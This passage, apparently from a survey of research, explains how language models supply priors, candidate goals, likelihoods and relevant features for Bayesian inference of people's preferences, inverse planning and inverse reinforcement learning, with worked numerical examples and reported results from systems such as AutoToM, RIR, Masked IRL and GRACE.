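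However, the score was the gain in accuracy since the start of the conversation, summed over time. It does not measure how good the first guess was, and a method that starts well has less room to gain. None of the comparisons removed GPT-4's ranking either. So the study supports explicit updating and careful choice of questions, but provides little evidence that the prior was good.

Several later systems use similar ideas. *BED-LLM* (2025) replaces the ten weights with a paragraph about a person's taste in films. Its recommendations beat those from prompting alone, most clearly when the model asking the questions and the model simulating the user were of different types. *GUIDE* (Tiwari and Jabarian, 2026) sets priors over investment preferences, but tests them only on simulated investors. *From Weights to Words* (2026) shows people their inferred preferences in plain language and uses their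 corrections as the centre of a Gaussian prior. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses other users' complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to occur together, much as meta-IRL learns from other tasks. Its predictions matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning.

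### Agentic-Priors: asking for prices

Arcanjo and colleagues' prior also has a direction. The weights in a reward have no natural unit, so a language model has little basis for choosing a number like −0.6, but its training text contains plenty about what people pay to save time. The system therefore asks the model how much a given traveller would pay to save an hour and converts the answer into a weight.

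As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model answers 30 Swiss francs for an hour of travel time, and the standard deviation across the options is 50 francs for price and 60 minutes for travel time. The system fixes the weight of price at −1 per standard deviation, so an extra 50 francs lowers the reward by one point. An extra 60 minutes is as bad as an extra 30 francs, so the weight of time is −30/50 = −0.6. The prior is a Gaussian with these two weights as its mean and a standard deviation of 1 for each.

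Now the traveller chooses between a slow train and a fast one that costs 50 francs more and saves 90 minutes. Under the mean weights, the time saved is worth 45 francs, 5 francs less than the extra fare, so the fast train scores 0.1 points lower. The exponential rule therefore gives it a probability of 47.5%. If the traveller takes it, the most probable weights move to −0.70 for price and −1.04 for time, which implies that an hour is worth 74 francs. This one choice more than doubles the estimate because the prior is so wide.

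Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven public datasets, with 100 users from each. The table shows the percentage of users' choices that each method predicted correctly before seeing any choices from that user. The language model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model with open weights.

| Dataset | Prior centred on zero | Language-model prior, task only | Language-model prior, with user's details | Language model predicts directly | Prior fitted to other users |
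|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or gasoline car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 74.5 |

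The largest gain, 40 points on the London trips, is partly due to a weak baseline. The prior centred on zero does worse there than random guessing, which would get 25%. Details such as age and income helped with travel and beer but not with cars or credit cards, so most of the value came from general knowledge of the task. AutoElicit was more accurate on the Swiss data (about 69%) and less accurate on three other datasets. The seven datasets have been public for years, some for decades, and the training text may include published analyses of them. Some of the gain could therefore be recall, which Renda and colleagues' random combinations were designed to prevent.

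To measure how much survey data the language-model prior was worth, Arcanjo and colleagues compared it with ordinary hierarchical priors fitted to surveys of increasing size. It was worth between 6 and 40 surveyed users by log-loss, but about 6 at most by accuracy, except for beer (about 65). With 25 or more surveyed users, the survey's own average was at least as good as the language model's on every dataset. The language-model prior's advantage over a prior centred on zero also faded as the user made choices, and on three datasets a single choice closed the gap in accuracy. This is to be expected, since one choice can move the language-model prior from 30 francs to 74.

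### Do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Arcanjo and colleagues also put the user's earlier choices in the prompt and had the language model predict the next one directly. Direct prediction was never significantly more accurate than the explicit update, and on some datasets it fell up to 17 points behind as choices accumulated.

Imran and colleagues tested whether language models' token probabilities update according to Bayes' rule. They measured a model's prior for statements such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen", the probability of some evidence given each statement, and the probability of each statement after the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the change in log odds should equal the log likelihood ratio. In models of up to 15 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions, the two correlated at 0.48 to 0.74, and larger models did better. But the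 observed change was only 0.3 to 0.5 times as large as it should have been, so at 0.4, five demonstrations would have the effect of two.

Zhu and Griffiths' procedure stays surprisingly accurate when the model updates too weakly on evidence. Suppose a model's prior gives reward B a probability of 90%, and each observation points to the right reward 80% of the time. If the model counts evidence at 0.4 of its proper strength, the chain of answers settles at 91.4% for B. If the model ignored the evidence, the chain would settle at exactly 90%, because every answer would be a fresh draw from the prior.

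Another test uses the fact that a Bayesian's expected belief after an observation equals their current belief. In the room with the laptop moved to the left, the user goes right with probability 96% under B and 40% under C. Suppose the robot gives B 70% and C 30%. Seeing the user go right would raise its probability for B to 85%, and seeing them go left would lower it to 13%. The robot expects the user to go right 79% of the time and left 21%, so the weighted average of the two results is still 70%.

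He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured the beliefs that language models expressed before and after reasoning about forecasts, paper reviews and value-laden questions from an online debate forum. Across models and prompts, beliefs that started high tended to rise and those that started low tended to fall. Forecasts were less accurate when this tendency was stronger.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how well language models infer a user's preferences. A simulated user chooses one of three flights in each of five rounds, and the assistant has to predict the choice. There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. The program's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Eight language models from 2024 and early 2025 reached between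 37% and 58% after five rounds, and most barely improved after the first. People reached 47%.

Qiu and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early wrong guesses, and the model's accuracy rose from 37% to 76%. Training on the correct answers raised it to only 61%. The skill carried over to choosing hotels and to online shopping. They left open whether newer models trained to reason in words would need this training.

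Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, decoded beliefs about the user's preferences from the internal activations of both trained versions of the same Gemma models. The version trained on correct answers held more information about the user than its recommendations used, which is an argument for extracting the beliefs and calculating the choice separately. Qiu and colleagues had already found that this generally works better. They asked models to rate each of the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and computed the recommendation from the ratings.

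With 500 real people as users, the untrained models did well from the start but again failed to improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to people's predictable preferences, such as cheaper flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes a typical shortcut of untrained models, which is to assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. So these models had a useful prior but did not learn individual users' preferences.

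The models trained to imitate the Bayesian program were more accurate with real people than the program was. The program rules out any preference that conflicts with a choice, but real people's choices often conflicted with their stated preferences.

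## How do language models supply goals for Bayesian inverse planning?

Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian program could consider every possible traveller because there were only 624. A person in a kitchen might want too many things to list, so a program that infers goals from behaviour needs a way to come up with candidates. A language model can suggest some from a description of the scene.

*Inverse planning* infers a goal by asking which goal would make a planner act as the observed person did. It is a form of IRL in which every candidate reward is simple: each action costs something, and the task ends once the person reaches the goal. The method needs a prior over goals $P(g)$ and a planner, which is a program that works out how to reach a given goal. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, treat the person as Boltzmann-rational, so the probability $P(a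 \mid s, g)$ of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta C_g(s,a)}$, where $C_g(s,a)$ is the estimated cost of the cheapest route to goal $g$ that begins with that action. The planner is *boundedly rational*. Before each action it searches only up to a fixed budget, as a person with limited time would. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over goals after $t$ actions:

$$P(g \mid s_{0:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(a_\tau \mid s_{\tau-1}, g).$$

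The planner has to run once for every candidate goal, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of goals. Even a toy problem can have many, since about ten lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words.

### Propose, simulate, weight, resample

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, open-ended SIPS (for Sequential Inverse Plan Search), doesn't need a complete list. It keeps a small collection of $N$ candidate goals, each with a weight, and revises the collection after every action. They tested it on a game called Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks into a tower and an observer guesses the word. After each action, the algorithm goes through these steps:

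1. *Propose.* A cheap process looks at the current state and the latest action and suggests $N$ new goals. When someone puts the letter i on top of n and k, for instance, it may suggest "pink".
2. *Simulate.* The planner runs for each new goal and gives the probability of every action so far, not just the latest one.
3. *Weight.* Each new goal gets the weight
$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(a_\tau \mid s_{\tau-1}, g)}{q(g \mid s_t, a_t)},$$
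where $q$ is the probability that the cheap process would suggest $g$. For goals already in the collection, the algorithm multiplies the old weight by the probability of the latest action.
4. *Resample.* The algorithm draws $N$ goals from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, and merges duplicates by adding up their weights.

Suppose the builder now puts t on top of p. Someone spelling "pink" would have to take the t off again, which adds at least two moves. With $\beta = 1$, the move is about a seventh as probable as one on the shortest route ($e^{-2} \approx 0.14$), so "pink" soon drops out of the collection. A process that only completes words would keep producing "pink", because the letters i, n and k still look like the end of it.

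### A kettle, three goals and one prior

The division by $q$ in the weight is easy to leave out, especially when a language model proposes the goals. Suppose someone carries a kettle to the sink and runs hot water into it. A language model gives probability 0.7 to making tea, 0.2 to making soup and 0.1 to washing the kettle. A planner gives the observed actions probability 0.1 if the person is making tea, 0.1 if they are making soup and 0.8 if they are washing the kettle.

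| | Tea | Soup | Washing the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's proposals | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the actions | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Correct posterior | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Posterior with the prior counted twice | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Posterior with the prior left out | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The program counts the prior twice if it samples goals from the language model, so that tea makes up 70% of the samples, and then also multiplies the weight of each tea sample by 0.7. Dividing each weight by the proposal probability cancels the extra factor. If the program instead asks for a list of different goals and treats them all as equally likely, it leaves out the language model's prior over those goals.

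With the correct weights, the proposals don't have to match the prior. Suppose the hot tap makes a second process suggest washing 60% of the time, tea 30% and soup 10%. The weights are then 0.13 for washing, 0.23 for tea and 0.20 for soup. Multiplying each weight by how often its goal is suggested gives 0.08, 0.07 and 0.02, which give the same posterior as before. The second process only brings up the likelier goals sooner.

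As with missing rewards, weighting cannot give any probability to a goal that the language model never proposed. If the person is warming the kettle to thaw a frozen pipe and the model did not propose that goal, its probability stays at zero however well it explains the hot water. If washing is missing from the proposals, tea ends up with 78%. Open-ended SIPS reduces this risk by proposing goals again after every action and scoring each new goal on the whole history.

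The odds of tea to soup stay at 7 to 2 throughout because both goals predict the same actions, as avoiding the laptop and passing on the left did in the first room, so the odds come entirely from the language model.

### Does checking guesses with a planner help?

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' experiment, the proposals came from an *n-gram* model, a simple language model that predicts the next letter from the few letters before it. It completed whichever partial word the builder seemed to be working on. Each of the 100 participants saw eight of the 16 scenarios, and could enter several guesses and withdraw them as the tower grew. Some scenarios were straightforward. Others included blocks that made an obvious guess irrational, as in the "pink" example, began with moves that suggested the wrong word, or ended in an uncommon word such as "banish".

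The experimenters measured the overlap between each method's probabilities and the distribution of people's guesses. The overlap is 1 if the two are identical and about 0.33 if they agree on half of their probability. Open-ended SIPS scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many goals it kept. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposals without a planner scored 0.30 to 0.32. The guesses of one half of the participants overlapped with those of the other half by 0.44.

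These differences are small, and the experimenters had tuned the method to resemble people. The scenarios with irrational guesses are better evidence, because there both people and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate than the proposals alone. Open-ended SIPS resembled people most when it kept only two goals. It then shared one of their mistakes, holding on to an early wrong guess.

The planner helped most when the proposals were poor. One crude proposer completed a randomly chosen tower and on average gave the true word a probability of about 7%. Checking its proposals with the planner raised this to between 12% and 16%. For a better proposer, which completed the latest tower, the same check raised the probability from about 14% to between 16% and 18%.

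The prior over words came from how often each word appears in text, and it matched people poorly until the experimenters flattened it. The best fit used a temperature of 4. In the usual definition, this takes the fourth root of each frequency, so a word 10,000 times as common counts as only 10 times as probable. Arcanjo and colleagues similarly had to widen a language model's priors over preferences. How often people write about something is a guide to what they want in a particular situation, but the probabilities are too extreme to use directly.

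Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that large language models could later supply similar statistics about which subgoals go together in everyday life, such as boiling water and then making tea.

### A language model that scores instructions

A large language model can also be used only to handle what people say, not to supply goals. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, studied a human and a robot who work together in a maze to fetch one of four coloured gems. Locked doors block some of the gems, and the human can ask the robot for help. An outside observer infers which gem the team wants, starting from a uniform prior over the four.

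For each gem, the planner finds the best joint plan, and a rule picks out the robot's important actions, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. GPT-3 then gives the probability that someone requesting those actions would use the human's words. Its prompt contains seven examples of actions paired with requests.

In one maze, the human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The yellow and blue gems are nearer to the blue door and the red gem is nearer to the red door, so GPT-3 assigns the sentence a far higher probability if the human wants the yellow or blue gem than if they want the red one. The human can reach the green gem without help. A fixed rule, rather than GPT-3, covers that case by setting the chance that the human says anything at only 5% when no help is needed.

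The posteriors had a correlation of 0.965 with the judgements of human observers who heard the instructions, compared with 0.87 for a version that ignored the instructions. At the start, the version with instructions gave the true gem an average probability of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for the version without them. People averaged 0.51 with instructions and 0.23 without.

Ying and colleagues didn't compare their method with a language model that infers the goal directly, so the study is better evidence for the value of instructions than for the value of the planner. The inference was also sensitive to people standing idle for a few steps, which the exponential rule treats as a serious mistake. CLIPS, a 2024 successor by the same researchers, puts this inference inside an assistant that has to act while the goal is still uncertain.

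### Rational Inverse Reasoning: goals written as programs

A robot arm that learns from demonstrations needs more detailed goals than "the blue gem". *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents a goal as a short Python program. The program takes any scene and returns a task for the robot's planner, with goals, their order and constraints to satisfy along the way. For example, a program for putting utensils upright into a pot in order of size returns a different task in a kitchen with different utensils. The learner sees one to three demonstrations and gets no description in words.

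The method, RIR, has a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, propose the programs, and a planner scores them:

1. A reconstruction step turns the camera images into a list of objects with their positions and relations, such as "the mug is on the coaster".
2. The vision-language model looks at the demonstrations and writes a set of candidate programs.
3. A quick check discards any program whose task the demonstrator didn't complete.
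4. For each remaining program, the planner finds the sequences of picks and placements that match the demonstration, as well as other sequences that would have completed the same task. It tries out many motions for each sequence and records their costs.
5. The program's score is higher if the demonstrator's choices look sensible next to the alternatives.
6. The vision-language model sees the scores and the reasons for failures, and writes a better set. After a few rounds, the program with the highest score wins.

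Step 5 uses the exponential rule twice, to choose a sequence and then to choose a motion that carries it out. A sequence is judged by its *free energy*, which depends on how many cheap motions it has and not only on the cheapest:

$$F = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\beta c_j}\Big).$$

Here $c_j$ is the cost of the $j$-th motion, and failed motions add nothing to the sum. Suppose every motion for one sequence succeeds at a cost of 2, while only one in ten motions for a second sequence succeeds, at a cost of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the free energies are 2.0 and 3.3, so a demonstrator would choose the first sequence 3.7 times as often, even though the second has the lowest-cost motion.

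The alternatives matter because a detour is evidence of a purpose only if a more direct route was available. Precision is also evidence. Suppose someone keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, and only one in 20 of the low-effort ways to get it there would keep it upright. The program "on the coaster, upright" then scores 20 times as high as "on the coaster". Three such demonstrations would make the factor 8,000.

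Zandonati and colleagues tested RIR in a simulated world of flat shapes and on a real robot arm. The comparison system used the same kind of vision-language model, which could revise its own programs but got no feedback from the planner. The table gives the percentage of new scenes in which the inferred program led to the right behaviour.

| Test | Demonstrations | RIR | Vision-language model alone |
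|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, where to put what | 1 | 30 | 19 |
| Flat shapes, where to put what | 3 | 59 | 22 |
| Flat shapes, with conditions or counting | 3 | 24 | 14 |
| Robot arm, four long tasks | 3 | 57 | 10 |

Going from one demonstration to three helped RIR much more than it helped the vision-language model alone, which suggests that the planner's scores make extra demonstrations useful. On the robot arm, the model alone never found the right program, and its few successes were accidents. The 47-point gap there overstates the planner's contribution, since a version of the model that didn't see the reconstructed scene did better than 10%. Zandonati and colleagues report a 28-point lead for three demonstrations. The robot results also rest on four tasks, and RIR found the right program for the same three whether it saw one demonstration or three.

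RIR assigns zero probability to any goal that the demonstrator didn't reach. If someone holds a mug over the coaster and is then called away, RIR cannot infer that the mug belongs on the coaster. Zandonati and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but accept it because it makes the search much faster. RIR can still infer the goal if the person first puts the mug in the wrong place and then moves it to the coaster.

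The vision-language model affects the result only through the programs it suggests. The final score contains the likelihood and an optional bonus for short programs, but not the probability the model would assign to each program. This corresponds to the row of the kettle example with the prior left out. If the model proposed both "keep away from the laptop" and "pass on the left" in the room with the cup, the planner would score them the same, and the model's information that people care about laptops would not affect the ranking. Asking the model for a probability for each program would bring that information back, but it is difficult to read probabilities from a language model.

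### Systems that answer questions about other people's goals

Another group of systems comes from research on *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what other people believe and want. In most of them, a language model also replaces the planner.

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of 600 two-choice questions based on 134 simulated videos of people looking for things in an apartment. In one example, Mary walks to a kitchen cabinet that contains a bag of chips, opens it and closes it. The question is whether she has been looking for the chips or for a condiment bottle. The bottle is the better answer, because someone who wanted the chips would have taken them.

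Jin and colleagues' system, BIP-ALM, turns the video and the text into a list of objects and actions, and each answer into a goal and a belief, such as "wants the bottle and thinks it is in the cabinet". A small language model, trained on 1,000 other simulated videos, then gives the probability of each observed action under each answer. Suppose it gives closing the cabinet empty-handed a probability of 0.05 if Mary wants the chips and 0.9 if she wants the bottle. This action then favors the bottle by 18 to 1.

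BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, and people answered 93.0%. GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, answered 44.0%, which is worse than guessing. On questions like the one about Mary, it scored 4.0%. Jin and colleagues suspect that it assumed the person must want something inside the container they opened. A score that low reflects a consistent mistake, and correcting it would raise GPT-4V's total considerably. BIP-ALM also had training data from the same simulator, but small language models without this training still did better inside BIP-ALM than GPT-4 did alone, so the gain doesn't come only from the training.

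LIMP extends the approach to several people who talk to each other, and uses a language model to judge how likely their actions and remarks would be if each answer were true. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that BIP-ALM and LIMP have been tested only on multiple-choice questions. Those questions supply the candidate goals, so the results don't show whether a language model can find the right goal on its own.

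Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, used the language model to generate the goals too. Their system, LAIP, prompts it for 20 hypotheses about what a person likes and then, separately for each hypothesis, for the probability of each available action. An ordinary program applies Bayes' rule to the outputs.

In one test, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. LAIP gave this hypothesis a probability of 48%. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model LAIP used, gave it 1% when asked directly and 12% when asked to reason step by step.

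A more open test used a simulated office worker, Alice, who likes Thai and Indian food. In three of the four observed meals, illness or a lack of choice led her to eat something else. GPT-4o alone assigned a 62% probability to the hypotheses that Alice likes plain or comfort food, and 5% to her real preferences. LAIP assigned her real preferences 37%. It does better because it estimates what people with each taste would do in the circumstances, so ordering soup is weak evidence of taste when nearly anyone would order it.

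Gelpí and colleagues also let the language model do the final calculation. This made no difference with GPT-4o, but smaller models such as Mixtral and Gemma 2 did worse. Better models thus no longer need help with the arithmetic, though GPT-4o still did better when asked about each hypothesis separately.

BIP-ALM, LIMP and LAIP each work with a fixed idea of which hidden variables matter, such as the goal and the belief. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let the system choose them. AutoToM starts with the fewest variables that could answer the question. A language model suggests a few values for each and estimates every probability that Bayes' rule needs. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM adds a variable or looks further back in time, and keeps the change if it raises

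$$U = -H - \alpha\, n,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer, $n$ is the number of hidden variables and $\alpha$ is a small cost for each of them.

In one question, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey nibbles them without Kavya noticing, and Kavya starts arranging them into a bouquet. The task is to infer whether Kavya believes the roses are still fresh. When AutoToM models only the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what Kavya believes, it gives a probability of 50%. Adding Kavya's goal and action provides evidence that Kavya believes the roses are fresh, because someone who knew they were damaged would be unlikely to use them in an anniversary bouquet.

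The rule favors confidence, so it would also accept a set of variables that gives a confident wrong answer. This did little harm on the tests, where AutoToM averaged 80.9%, against 82.7% when the researchers specified the variables by hand. Its lead over GPT-4o alone ranged from 4.5 points on a set of short everyday stories to 31.5 on Jin and colleagues' apartment questions, which have long descriptions.

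| System | What the language model supplies | Test | System's score | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM | Probability of the actions | Apartment questions, with video | 76.7% | 44.0% (GPT-4V) |
| LIMP | Probability of actions and remarks | Questions about several people | 76.6% | 63.6% (GPT-4o) |
| LAIP | Hypotheses and probability of the actions | Apartment questions about goals, text only | 67.5% | 34.0% (GPT-4) |
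| AutoToM | Hypotheses, all probabilities and the choice of variables | Average of five tests | 80.9% | 63.4% (GPT-4o) |

The scores are good evidence that explicit inference helped the language models in the table, which date from 2023 and 2024. Much stronger models exist now, so the scores are weak evidence of how much it would help today.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the idea to a person and a robot who build something together but see it from different sides. The robot doesn't know what the person is trying to build. For each candidate design, a language model predicts what the person would do, and a second call to the model compares the prediction with what the person did. The resulting probabilities go to the robot's planner and to the module that talks to the person. RIR, by contrast, keeps only its best program,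 so the robot has no record of its uncertainty.

### When one model both proposes and judges

In LAIP and AutoToM, one language model suggests the goals and also estimates how well they explain the behaviour. A mistaken assumption about people can therefore enter the calculation twice, even if the program counts the prior correctly. Suppose the model associates kettles with tea so strongly that it gives the hot water a probability of 0.4 for someone making tea, where the planner gave 0.1. The posterior for tea is then 74% instead of 41%. If a second action has the same probabilities, the planner's likelihoods raise the posterior for washing to 88%, while the biased likelihoods still leave tea at 63%.

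Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM's language model sometimes gives inaccurate likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, and Jin and colleagues found occasional errors of this kind in BIP-ALM. These likelihoods also depend on the language model's assumptions about how rational people are, which are harder to inspect than a planner's rationality setting. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose stereotyped goals or actions, which the inference could then entrench. They also warn against treating the results as more rational just because a formula produced them.

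Zandonati and colleagues' planner provides an independent check because it has no built-in information about what people usually want. But somebody had to build it, it only covers picking up, moving and putting down objects, and no such planner exists for a florist's beliefs about roses.

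## Can a language model say which features of a demonstration matter?

A language model can name the features that a reward may depend on, such as the distance to the laptop, instead of proposing whole goals. The demonstrations then determine how much each feature counts and in which direction. In simulations by Hwang and colleagues, a robot carries a mug for users who each like, dislike or ignore five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. That makes 242 possible rewards. If a language model correctly rules out three features, only 8 remain for the demonstrations to distinguish.

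### Masked IRL: training a reward to ignore things

Masked IRL (Hwang et al., ICRA 2026) describes each moment with 19 numbers: the position and rotation of the robot's hand, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. Every demonstration comes with an instruction.

1. *Clarify.* GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the user only said "Stay away", and the demonstrated path keeps further from the table than the shortest path does, GPT-5 rewrites the instruction as "Stay away from the table". If two readings fit, it returns both.
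2. *Mask.* GPT-4o marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps only the positions of the hand and the laptop.
3. *Train.* A neural network $r_\theta(s \mid \ell)$ scores a state $s$ given an instruction $\ell$. It learns by maximum-entropy IRL, with $\lambda$ times the following penalty added to the loss:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s \in \tau}\ \sum_{j:\,m_j=0} \Delta_j(s)\Big].$$

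Here $\Delta_j(s)$ is the size of the change in the reward when the algorithm adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the $j$-th element of state $s$. The average is over the demonstrations $\tau$ with their instructions and masks. The penalty is zero if the reward doesn't depend on any element that the mask marks as irrelevant. If the reward is a weighted sum of the elements, each element marked as irrelevant adds a term proportional to the absolute value of its weight. The penalty then acts like a Laplacian prior centred on zero, but only for the weights of elements that the language model marks as irrelevant.

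The mask removes rewards based on things like the person's position, but it doesn't by itself separate avoiding the laptop (reward B) from passing on the left (reward C). Reward B needs the hand's position to measure the hand's distance from the laptop, and reward C needs nothing else, so C incurs no penalty. The demonstrations came from 20 arrangements of the objects, and that variety has to rule out C.

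Hwang and colleagues compared Masked IRL with a network that receives the instruction but has no mask. Masked IRL's learned reward picked the better of two paths up to 15% more often, and the network without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. For a test on a real robot arm, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The gap between the chosen path and the best available one was 44.8% smaller with Masked IRL than with the network without a mask, and 59.4% smaller when Masked IRL had perfect masks.

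In most of these tests, the instructions came from the user's true reward. GPT-4o therefore had to translate words into state elements, but didn't have to guess what the user cared about. A harder test used instructions that left something out, such as "Stay close" or just "Table". GPT-5's readings included the right one 76.4% of the time. The masks compared as follows:

| Instruction | Kept elements that are relevant | Relevant elements that are kept |
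|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Clarifying the instructions removed many irrelevant elements but also lost a few additional relevant ones. Masked IRL with clarified instructions scored 21.4% higher on new preferences than the network without a mask did with vague ones. This somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the experimenters trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, and a robot in a home wouldn't have a way to identify that round.

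### What happens when the mask is wrong

If a mask keeps an irrelevant element, some ambiguity remains, and more demonstrations may resolve it. Dropping a relevant element is worse. Hwang and colleagues tried setting masked elements to zero instead of penalising them, and this did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially when there were many demonstrations. The penalty did much better because demonstrations can outweigh it.

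Suppose a reward in the cup room has just one weight, a laptop penalty of 1.79, and the user takes the left route 60% of the time. The language model wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, and the mask subtracts 1 unit of log-likelihood for each point of the weight. The best estimate of the laptop penalty is then 0.98 after 5 demonstrations, 1.59 after 20 and 1.75 after 100. If the robot can't see the laptop, the estimate stays at zero.

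But if the reward can also include a bonus for passing on the left, that bonus will explain the same demonstrations without incurring the mask's soft penalty. The laptop penalty then stays at zero as long as the laptop stays on the right. A soft penalty protects against a wrong mask only if no other feature explains the behaviour equally well.

### Where the idea came from and where it went

The idea of getting a mask from a language model goes back to *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), which used the mask to train a policy directly, with no reward. The researchers gave GPT-4 a list of 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, and asked it which mattered for a task such as fetching something that holds water. Their program then blanked out everything else in the robot's image. The resulting policies did about as well as those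 trained on hand-picked features, which took people much more time to specify.

The task description often leaves out what the user cares about. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of scenes in which the user behaved differently for no stated reason. A user might move a can straight over a shirt on the floor but go around a drill. GPT-4 then guessed the hidden preference, which here was to avoid electronics. A robot trained this way also went around a laptop, although no demonstration had included one. In simulation, the method did significantly better than competing methods on four of nine tasks.

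*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to IRL with a system called ALGAE. ALGAE shows GPT-4o a demonstration next to the best path under the current reward and asks for one feature that explains the difference. GPT-4o writes code to compute the feature, IRL gives it a weight, and the loop repeats until the reward reproduces the demonstration. A reward whose only feature is "distance to the laptop" cannot learn "pass on the left", which a mask over raw positions would still allow.

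The experimenters tested ALGAE's rewards by moving the robot's destination and scoring the resulting paths from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For keeping a cup away from a laptop, ALGAE scored 0.90. The score was 0.53 when GPT-4o listed all the features in advance and 0.63 when it also chose the weights. GPT-4o tended to include many irrelevant features. But for keeping away from the person, ALGAE scored 0.66 and GPT-4o's own reward scored 0.67. The experimenters also used the true features to decide when ALGAE's loop should stop, which a real robot couldn't do.

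Later work lets the list of features change in more ways. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer a general intent, such as packing art supplies, from demonstrations with a paintbrush. When the robot then encounters modelling clay, it scores the clay as if it were a paintbrush. This improved on the next best way of matching objects by 20% on two tasks and by 7% on two others. However, the inferred intents varied unpredictably in how general they were.

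FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), edits its list of relevant features after each correction from the user. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds the laptop, widens it to all electronics and drops a bowl that no longer seems relevant. In a simulated task that needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99, compared with 0.69 for ALGAE, which can only add features, and 0.83 for a method that can only remove them. Twelve people who corrected a simulated robot also rated FLEX best at understanding their intent. But the experimenters chose the preferences, and all were common sense, like keeping a lit candle away from tissues.

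### GRACE: writing the whole reward as code

ALGAE writes code for one feature at a time. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the whole reward as a Python program and revise it until it separates expert behaviour from other behaviour. The search works as follows:

1. The language model sees some expert trajectories and writes a first set of programs.
2. Each program $r$ gets a fitness score,
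$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{negative}}[\log(1 - D_r(s))],$$
where $D_r$ is the classifier from adversarial IRL with the program's output as the reward. The negative states come from an agent that acts at random, for example.
3. The search picks programs with a probability that grows exponentially with fitness. The language model gets the code of each one, along with states that it scored badly, and writes a corrected version. The best 20 programs survive, and the cycle repeats up to 100 times.
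4. If needed, an agent trains on the best program. Its trajectories become new negative examples, which expose rewards that an agent can collect without doing the task.

In BabyAI, a grid world with instructions like "go to the red ball", an early program had the wrong code number for yellow, which the search had corrected by the tenth round.

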